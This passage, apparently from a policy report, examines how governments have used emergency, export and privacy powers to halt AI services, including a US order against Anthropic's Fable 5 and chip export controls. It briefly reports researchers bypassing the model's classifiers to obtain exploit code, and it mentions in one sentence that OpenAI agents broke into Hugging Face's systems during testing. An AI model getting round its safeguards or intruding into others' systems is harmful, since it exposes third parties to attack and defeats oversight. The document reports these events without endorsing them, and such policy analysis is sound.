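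Six elections is a very small sample, however, and the method identifies combinations of conditions that always accompany a shutdown, so it doesn't estimate how much ownership adds to the likelihood of one. Shutdowns might also have prevented some violence that the data would otherwise have included. Freyburg and Garbe found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to own a provider. This counts against the suspicion that repressive governments had generally kept a stake in order to censor, though one or two may have done so.

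Private ownership wasn't much protection either. When Uganda ordered providers to block social media on polling day in 2016, the major companies obeyed, although the state didn't hold a majority stake in any of them. Vodafone Uganda, a smaller provider with mainly British and Dutch owners, stayed connected.

### More use and more misuse

Officials can use a power more often without misusing it more often. Most of the studies count uses of a power and don't judge whether each use was justified. In Chicago, civilian injuries didn't change significantly when officers got Tasers, and the London trial found no increase in complaints or in injuries to suspects. These results are reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the extra force was necessary.

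States of emergency offer more direct evidence of misuse. In *Emergencies*, a study of natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found that basic human rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to call, so ease of activation was associated with more abuse as well as more use. They also found, unexpectedly, that more people died in disasters where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers, even after allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. They think governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That is possible, but the number of people affected is a crude measure of a disaster's severity.

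During the pandemic, governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to arrest or obstruct journalists. The size of the emergency powers in their constitutions mattered more, at least in autocracies, where 52% of governments with large powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with small powers. Democracies showed no clear difference of this kind.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, checked 853 emergency declarations against the relevant constitutions and judged 115, or about 13%, unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more likely where declarations needed approval from a second chamber of parliament. This may only be because a stricter procedure has more rules to break. But it also suggests a risk for laws on AI halts, because an extra approval could discourage officials who obey the law while others ignore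 it.

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Reverse causation is a serious problem, because a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has a good reason to declare an emergency. Wars and economic crises can also damage democracies whether or not anyone declares one.

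### Ready powers that people don't use

The escalator incident near Boston is the clearest case of a power that was easy to use but that nobody used in time. Pressing the stop button needed no expertise or permission, and the man was visibly in distress. Two riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, according to Perez, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator.

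The threshold model predicts that somebody would have pressed the button within seconds, because pressing it took almost no effort and the danger was obvious. But the model assumes that a particular person has accepted the decision as theirs. When everyone present is allowed to act, each person can leave it to someone else. A government that gives several agencies the power to halt AI could run into the same problem.

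Perez cites research on public conflicts in which at least one bystander intervened nine times out of ten, and he doesn't present the escalator accident as typical. The accident therefore shows that people may not press a stop button even when doing so is easy, but not that they usually fail to act. He also points out that anyone can press the button for no reason, and that a sudden stop can injure riders.

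Governments usually have more deliberate reasons to hold back. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were less likely to declare an emergency in election years, probably because they thought voters would dislike it. African democracies with their own internet providers seem to have shown similar restraint in the 14 elections when they left the network alone.

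### How far the findings carry over to AI

A halt on a popular frontier model would affect a large company and many users at once, whereas a police officer usually decides whether to use a Taser on one person, and does so often. The Chicago results are therefore weak evidence of how often a minister would shut down an entire model. They are more relevant to the milder orders in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as cutting off particular users or disabling one capability. If an agency could issue those routinely, it might well issue them in addition to severe orders, raising the total. The retraining suggests that teaching officials about the harm an order can do and their own liability might limit the increase.

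Fordham's main finding is a poor guide to AI halts because armed force mostly harms foreigners, while an American halt could hurt American firms and voters. But he also found that the link between military spending and the use of force weakened as the US moved towards fewer, more valuable weapons and relatively well-paid personnel. Leaders may hesitate more when each use puts something valuable at risk. They might likewise hesitate to use a switch that can only stop everything, such as the one Buterin proposed.

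The studies of emergencies concern governments, which would also be the ones ordering AI halts, but governments gain different things from the two powers. Declaring an emergency can free a government from parliament and the courts and let it censor the press, whereas ordering a halt mainly gives it leverage over an AI company. If the gain influences governments as much as the pandemic data suggest, lawmakers should worry about anything that would make halts more rewarding, such as letting officials use the halted model themselves or extract concessions in return for lifting the order.

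African internet shutdowns are the closest parallel to an AI halt, because in both cases a government orders a few companies to cut off a digital service that many people use. The Republic of Congo had only three licensed internet providers when its government ordered a shutdown in 2016, and frontier AI is also concentrated in a few firms. The restraint of the democracies is encouraging but may not extend to AI. A democratic government has almost no respectable reason to shut down the internet during an election, but it could always cite a danger, sincerely or not, to justify halting an AI model.

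Russia's filtering devices are most relevant to chips that run only with official authorisation, because both would let the state act without going through a company. A company that has to carry out an order can object, publicise it or go to court. Remote control could remove much of this resistance, but Russia is a wartime autocracy and so a poor guide to how often a democracy would take advantage of that.

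Readiness lowers the threshold by a smaller proportion when a halt would cause more disruption. In the earlier example, removing an activation cost of 100 cuts the honest official's threshold from 15% to 5%. If the halt would cost 500 instead of 50 because millions of people depend on the model, the same preparation cuts the threshold only from 60% to 50%. Ready enforcement capacity should therefore make the biggest proportional difference for models that few people rely on, including those still in training. The June order against Anthropic came so soon after Fable 5's release that few customers could have built their work around the model.

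## How governments have used existing powers to stop AI services

Governments have stopped or restricted a few AI services with powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. These cases provide more direct evidence about AI than police Tasers and states of emergency, which are only rough substitutes. The US Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic in June 2026, three months after the Pentagon used procurement law against it. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against ChatGPT in 2023 and against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. Four cases are too few to estimate how often officials misuse such powers, but they show what officials did when they already had legal authority, or thought they did.

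### The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests) to divert questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez describes. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies.

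The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred access by foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials cited national security authorities but gave no details of their concern. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed online.

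The likely legal tool was an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the usual draft rule or public comments. Officials don't have to publish such a letter, and this one was still unpublished in October. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court.

Export law also explains why the order focused on nationality. It governs transfers to foreigners, and its "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in San Francisco as exporting it to that person's home country. But a way around a model's safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order exactly as written, it would have cut off some of its own researchers while leaving American hackers with access.

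Rozenshtein notes that no government had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, apparently because existing law didn't clearly cover it. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, but it expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models. Perez concludes that the order gave the Commerce Department no legal basis for the letter.

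### What the bypass showed

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Amazon had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

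Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials turned to export law only after Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass. It did not mention a request to fix anything in either of its public statements. If Sacks is right, the government tried a milder measure before using the most severe one available, rather than starting with it.

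Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce it. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. In that case, the harm the halt caused would not have been justified even if the bypass was known for certain to work.

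Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This claim would be more convincing if CAISI had published its findings itself.

The best argument for the order is that officials couldn't rule out a worse bypass than the first. Fable 5 shared its underlying abilities with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic also thinks somebody will probably find a bypass someday that unlocks a wide range of those abilities. But every company's safeguards have some weakness, and Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

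The halt was probably a mistake, given the information available that evening. Anthropic was already saying on 12 June that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and officials could have checked this within days. It is much harder to tell whether they made the mistake in good faith.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and computing power for research, though some of this continued existing cooperation.

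### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The June order came during another dispute between Anthropic and the government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The company's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

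The US government's internal papers came out in court. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same product as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

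Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the label on social media, adding that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Emil Michael, an under secretary, did not write the four-page memo on the risk until the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday Michael emailed Anthropic to say he thought they were "very close" to a new contract.

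Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had been labeled a supply chain risk before Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which kept running for everyone else, so the label did not halt the service. But it shows how officials use a quick power against a single AI company, and judges have examined the label far more closely than the June order.

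Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had misused the statute. The evidence undermined the Pentagon's main fear, that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to models once the Pentagon installed them, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

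The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label under the other statute, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The law before the Washington court, passed in 2018, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority decided that this requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes its test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way of coercing suppliers.

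Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives more of the court's reasoning. Anthropic couldn't reach installed models, but it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the judges accepted that the Pentagon would need new versions. They also let Hegseth make a "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and expensive. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or be officially labelled a security threat.

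The courts also disagreed about motive. The Washington majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Judge Lin thought it had acted because Anthropic made the refusal public. On both accounts, the Pentagon objected to limits on what Claude would do and did not fear that Claude would do too much. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That is a real security concern, but people who want the power to halt AI are worried about nearly the opposite danger.

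The second label therefore still stands, nine months after Hegseth signed it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

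The dispute also shows that legal procedures may do little to slow a determined official. Before using the older statute, Hegseth had to consult other officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure would do and notify Congress. This took two working days, and nothing in the record shows which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered. Trump's instruction to the other agencies cited no statute, yet eight agencies besides the Pentagon ordered an end to their use of Claude, most within hours. The procedures did help Anthropic afterwards, because Judge Lin could assess the decision against them.

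### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. Ten days before the order, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, told people too little about this and didn't check users' ages.

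In April the Garante published a list of the changes it wanted. OpenAI added clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

The case against DeepSeek moved faster. On 28 January 2025, days after the chatbot became popular around the world, the Garante gave the two Chinese companies behind it 20 days to say what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They soon replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, and on 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Because DeepSeek rejected the Garante's authority, the two sides had no list of changes to negotiate and didn't reach a quick settlement, as OpenAI had.

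In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the company's earlier conduct. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) explains that the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its European base in February 2024. This put the Irish regulator in charge nine months before the Garante issued its fine. The ruling did not concern the block, and the court didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

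This ruling doesn't undermine the 2023 block, because any national authority can act against a company that has no recognised base in the European Union. National authorities can also take urgent measures against companies that have one, but European law limits these to three months. A new Italian block on ChatGPT would therefore have an expiry date, unlike an order under the AI Kill Switch Act.

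In 2023, every data protection authority in the European Union had the same power over ChatGPT, but only Italy's used it. The law, the product and the evidence were the same everywhere, which makes this a better comparison than most studies of other powers offer. It shows that having a ready power doesn't lead most officials to use it. But it takes only one willing authority to block a service. If each of 27 authorities independently had a 4% chance of blocking a chatbot, the chance that at least one would do so would be about two in three. Sharing a power among many agencies can therefore lead to more halts, as well as to inaction like that at the escalator near Boston. One keen authority does less damage, though, when it can block a service only in its own country.

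### The cases compared

| | June order | Pentagon label | ChatGPT in Italy | DeepSeek in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three days after release | Four days from public announcement to signature | Ten days after the data breach | Two days after the first questions |
| Was the evidence adequate? | Probably not: other models could do the same | Not for sabotage; nobody disputes the refusal of terms | Yes for the breach; courts never tested the rest | Partly: the company denied that the law applied |
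| Was the motive safety? | Disputed | Courts disagree | Privacy | Privacy |
| Were similar firms treated alike? | No | All faced the same demand; only Anthropic got the label | No similar chatbot was as prominent in Italy | Stricter than for OpenAI, which negotiated |
| How did it end? | By agreement, after 19 days | One label blocked after 23 days; the other stands | By agreement, after four weeks | No quick settlement |
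| Would it have happened without a ready power? | Probably not | Officials announced it before checking their powers | No | Probably not |

In all four cases, officials acted after something real had happened. Amazon had found a bypass, Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI had exposed users' data and DeepSeek had rejected Italian jurisdiction. It is less clear whether these events justified such severe responses, and that is harder for a court or a journalist to judge than whether officials lied. A law that requires an incident before a halt would therefore have blocked few of these measures.

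Courts did little to shorten the halts. Judge Lin took 17 days, which is quick for a court, but a similar wait would have used up most of the 19-day June shutdown. The Rome court ruled almost three years after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. The June shutdown and the ChatGPT block both ended when the company changed its product and the government accepted the change. Judicial review seems better suited to measures that last for months, such as the Pentagon's label. For a short halt, what officials must show before acting matters much more than later review by a court.

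The June order is the strongest evidence here that a ready power can cause a halt. Without it, officials might have relied on a request, as they did when OpenAI delayed a release that month, but according to Sacks, Anthropic had already refused one. They could also have written a new rule, which usually takes months. Anthropic fixed the bypass in under three weeks, so a slower procedure would probably have ended with a fix and no shutdown. Critics of powers that are easy to invoke predict this kind of shutdown. Supporters can reply that Anthropic might have taken much longer to fix a flaw it thought harmless if its newest product had still been on sale.

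The Pentagon's label complicates the argument that officials need a power before they can misuse it. Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but he announced the ban anyway. Before any court acted, more than a hundred businesses had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work on a federal project. Judge Lin struck down the ban on contractors because Hegseth lacked the authority to impose it, but the label, which rests on a broad 2018 law, remains.

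None of these governments had full enforcement capacity ready. The Commerce Department had the legal power to issue an order quickly, but neither it nor Anthropic had prepared a way to carry out the order precisely. The Garante could forbid a company to process data but depended on the company to switch off the service. The cases therefore show what happens when legal authority is ready but the other parts of enforcement capacity are not. This may be the worst combination, because officials can act at once, but only crudely and with little time to learn whether they should.

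### Two readings of the June order

On one reading, officials had a tool that was easy to use and had no standards attached, and they used it against a company they already disliked. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its label in the first week of June. When the export order followed days later, Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, although Anthropic's tests suggest that several could do what had alarmed officials. Bad faith is also more plausible because Judge Lin concluded that parts of the same administration had used national security as a pretext against Anthropic that spring.

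But the Commerce Department sent the letter, and Judge Lin's findings mainly concerned the White House and the Pentagon. Other parts of the government were on good terms with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with it on an earlier Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was reportedly using. The warning in June came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The government also lifted the order within three weeks, which it would have had little reason to do if it were set on punishing the company, unless it mainly wanted concessions. Officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model in the same month, so they were probably worried about more than one company.

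The other explanation is that officials lacked a purpose-built process. Those who feared the bypass had no law under which they could order Anthropic to disable one capability, or give it a week to train a better classifier. They used export law, which is about foreigners, and so barred foreigners. They also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic admits that governments have no shared standard for when to act, and after the order it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed standard would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first of these.

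The order's breadth also caused harm abroad. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) points out that allied governments learned in June that they could lose access overnight because of an American decision. American officials bear little of that harm, which is another reason to expect them to set the threshold for restricting AI too low.

The poor legal tool helps explain why the shutdown was so broad, but not why officials acted on a weakness that other models apparently shared. Dislike of Anthropic could explain that choice, but so could haste, because Amazon's report was about Fable 5 and officials may not have thought to test other models. The law was not the only reason for the breadth. Rozenshtein suggests that export controls might cover only the model's weights, or only certain dangerous outputs. By Anthropic's account, the Commerce Department chose the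 widest option, covering all foreign access.

If officials used a flaw as a pretext, Congress should first restrict the powers they already have, because a faster and more precise power to stop models would have made Anthropic easier to punish. If they acted in good faith but used an unsuitable power, Congress should give them a better one. In either case, a rule requiring officials to compare a suspect model with its rivals would have helped, because they would have had to show that Fable 5 could do something dangerous that other public models couldn't.

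Evidence that could settle the question probably exists in government files. Dates were important evidence in Judge Lin's case, where the memo justifying the label came after the announcement. For June, the equivalent would be messages showing whether anyone discussed an order against Anthropic before Amazon's report arrived. Correspondence from the days before the letter would show whether officials really asked for a repair and how long they allowed for it. Drafts of the letter would also help. Evidence that officials had a narrower version and rejected it without a security reason would support the first reading, while advice from government lawyers that a narrower order was legally impossible would support the second.

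CAISI's advice may be the most revealing document. Its staff had the skill to check quickly whether other models shared the weakness. If nobody asked them before 12 June, the order was careless at best. If they reported that the bypass was minor and officials went ahead anyway, it is hard to believe the order was an honest mistake.

How the government treats other companies will also help show whether its motive in June was political. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a real intrusion rather than a demonstration, and no reported export order against OpenAI followed. But OpenAI was still testing those agents internally, it paused training on its own initiative, and barring foreign customers would not have addressed the problem. A fairer comparison would be a similar bypass in a public model from a company on good terms with the administration. If officials gave that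 company two weeks to fix it quietly, the case for a political motive in June would be much stronger.

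## Whether AI controls are turned to trade protection and bargaining

Nobody has shown that officials acted against Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek to protect a domestic rival. Commercial motives are easier to find in the US controls on AI chips, which the government has tightened, loosened and charged for since April 2025.

A government can use powers meant for AI safety to help its own industry or to win concessions from a company or another country. Leading companies can also lobby for safety rules that cost their rivals more than themselves, and the officials who adopt those rules may believe they are reducing danger.

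### The H20 as a bargaining tool

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The main changes since April 2025 concern two chips made by the American company Nvidia, the H20 and the more powerful H200.

| Date | US action | Reason or terms officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | It might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
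| July 2025 | Promised to grant the licences | Trade talks; China already had an equivalent chip |
| August 2025 | Asked for 15% of H20 revenue from China | Trump wanted a payment in return for permission |
| January 2026 | Opened the H200 to case-by-case review, with a 25% tariff | US leadership in AI; dependence on foreign chips |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access to chips, and sales to five more countries | Chinese customers were getting round existing controls |

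Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits, and it expected the new requirement to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025). The government told Nvidia that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", but it lasted about three months.

Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the reversal by calling the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", where the US and China held trade talks in May and June. After the London talks, the US said it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In June, Bessent denied to Congress that this was a quid pro quo and cited the H20 restriction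 as evidence that the administration was getting tougher.

He also argued, separately from the talks, that a ban would only hurt Nvidia and push customers towards Chinese technology, because Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers already had an equivalent chip. If so, the restriction was probably achieving little in April too, unless Huawei had caught up within three months. But John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said an investigation had found that the H20 played a significant role in the rise of companies like DeepSeek. Both men could be right, since an American chip can still matter if Chinese factories can't make enough of their own.

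Bessent's remark shows that officials used the control as leverage once they had it, but not that they imposed it for that purpose. Moolenaar and the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had warned about the H20 on security grounds in January 2025, months before the trade talks.

### Charging for licences

In August 2025 Trump put a price on the H20 licences. He said he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "to pay us as a country something" (Dong 2026, *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*). Later that month, Nvidia's finance chief said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15% but had published no regulation (Fortune 2025). Bessent was already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

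The US cut of revenue from chip exports to China raised a legal problem because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application. Several former officials pointed this out to Export Compliance Daily (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). Krishnamoorthi objected that putting a price on security concerns would signal to China and America's allies that American principles were for sale.

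For the H200, the administration raised the share to 25% and collected it as an import tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, but a January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory to test samples from each shipment in the United States before the chips can go to China, so they have to enter the country first. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposes the 25% tariff but exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products and public bodies, so it applies mostly to chips on their way to China.

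The US government justified the tariff on the grounds that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence threatens national security. But the tariff exempts nearly every chip Americans use, so it can't do much to reduce that dependence. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) suggests that a court might see the scheme as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", the reverse of what the tariff law allows. It also gives the defence that Nvidia could avoid the tariff by making the chips in America, and that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use.

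The export rule favours American customers. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, requires the exporter to certify that no sale to China will delay an American order. It also limits shipments to China to half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers. The bureau says these conditions keep China's computing capability from overtaking America's.

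If national security includes staying ahead in AI, then helping American AI companies is a security measure by definition, and a protectionist motive becomes very hard to isolate. A law on AI halts would be harder to misuse for protectionism if it limited the grounds for a halt to specific physical or digital harms and left out competitiveness.

### China's own restrictions

In July 2026, the US official in charge of export controls told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had arrived in China despite US approval, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. China was issuing its own import licences case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but they had to keep most of their US-approved allowances, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland, according to James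 (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

By November about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, but did not say why or for how long (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

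Beijing's limits look more protectionist than Washington's, because they keep out a foreign product that Chinese companies want and leave more of the market to domestic chipmakers. But China also has a security reason to avoid depending on a supplier that a rival government can cut off. The US strengthened that reason in the H20 episode by using its own export control to bargain, which gave China a better argument for protecting Huawei.

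### When bargaining loosens a control

Most of these changes loosened controls, which complicates the concern that officials will restrict AI too readily. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relaxed controls from July 2025 to January 2026. Bargaining can evidently lead to too little restriction as well as too much.

In the threshold model, one official might make both mistakes. Suppose again that the danger would cause a loss of 1,000 and that keeping a control costs 50, so the control is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 5%. Another country now offers a concession that the official values at 60 if the control is lifted. Lifting it saves 50 and gains 60, so the official keeps the control only if the chance of danger exceeds 11%. The official also has a reason to impose a control when there is hardly any danger, in the hope of winning such a concession, provided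 that the other country makes it quickly.

Lifting a control when the danger is 8% isn't necessarily wrong. If the concession is worth 60 to the country, the country gives up protection worth 80 and gains 110, including the concession. If the concession is worth only 20 to the country and the rest is political credit for the official, the country gains only 70, and lifting the control is a mistake. Rare earths were very valuable to American manufacturers, so the July 2025 trade may have been sensible if the H20 mattered as little as Bessent said.

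Trading away export controls can also make later US warnings less credible. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said US allies would wonder why they should restrict their own exports to China when the US was prepared to trade its restrictions away. China's Foreign Ministry used the occasion to accuse the US of "weaponizing tech and trade issues". A worldwide AI halt would need other governments to believe a US warning about danger, and they have less reason to do so if the US has bargained away restrictions it justified with earlier warnings.

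Companies can also lobby for looser controls. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision, and Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that he had attended a $1-million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club three months before the H20 reversal. Neither fact proves that lobbying decided the policy.

In November 2026 the policy tightened again, days after Huang resigned while facing allegations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the new rule the latest sign of the scandal's influence on the administration. But the rule was "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and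 the National Security Council wrote and directed it. Bessent's department, which had bargained over the H20, therefore helped write the new restriction.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exclusion has a plausible security purpose, because US officials can probably supervise American companies more easily, but it still gives those companies a commercial advantage.

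### The emergency tariffs and the courts

The 2025 tariffs are a good test of how quickly courts correct a president who stretches a security law for economic ends. Trump imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law for dealing with unusual foreign threats, after declaring emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits. No president had used the law for tariffs before. He raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 125% within about a week.

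Small businesses and 12 states sued over the tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the law doesn't authorise tariffs. By then, the first tariffs had been in force for just over a year and the worldwide ones for more than ten months. Lower courts had ruled against them in 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed.

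Refunding the tariffs has taken longer. A trade judge ordered refunds for every importer, including those that hadn't sued, and the government was contesting that order in August, according to ABC News' *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers* (2026). The dispute later went to a federal appeals court (Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*). Customs has nevertheless been processing refunds in phases.

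The administration also charged new 10% tariffs from February to July 2026. Two importers sued over them only in December, after they had expired, in a case that could involve $31 billion of refunds (Bramwell (2026), in *Trump’s Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds*). So the courts did correct the president, but only after he had moved on to other tariffs. A refund repairs much of an importer's loss, but it would not bring back the customers of an AI company whose main model had been offline for a year.

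The ruling would also help such a company less than it might expect. IEEPA still lists the power to "prevent or prohibit" imports, exports and other transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Court held that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue, and the power to tax belongs to Congress. IEEPA may therefore still allow a president to forbid a transaction, even though it doesn't allow a president to charge for it.

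Three of the six justices in the majority also argued that courts shouldn't read sweeping powers into vague statutes, even in emergencies. That reasoning would help a company fighting a halt based on an old law, but a majority of the Court didn't adopt it.

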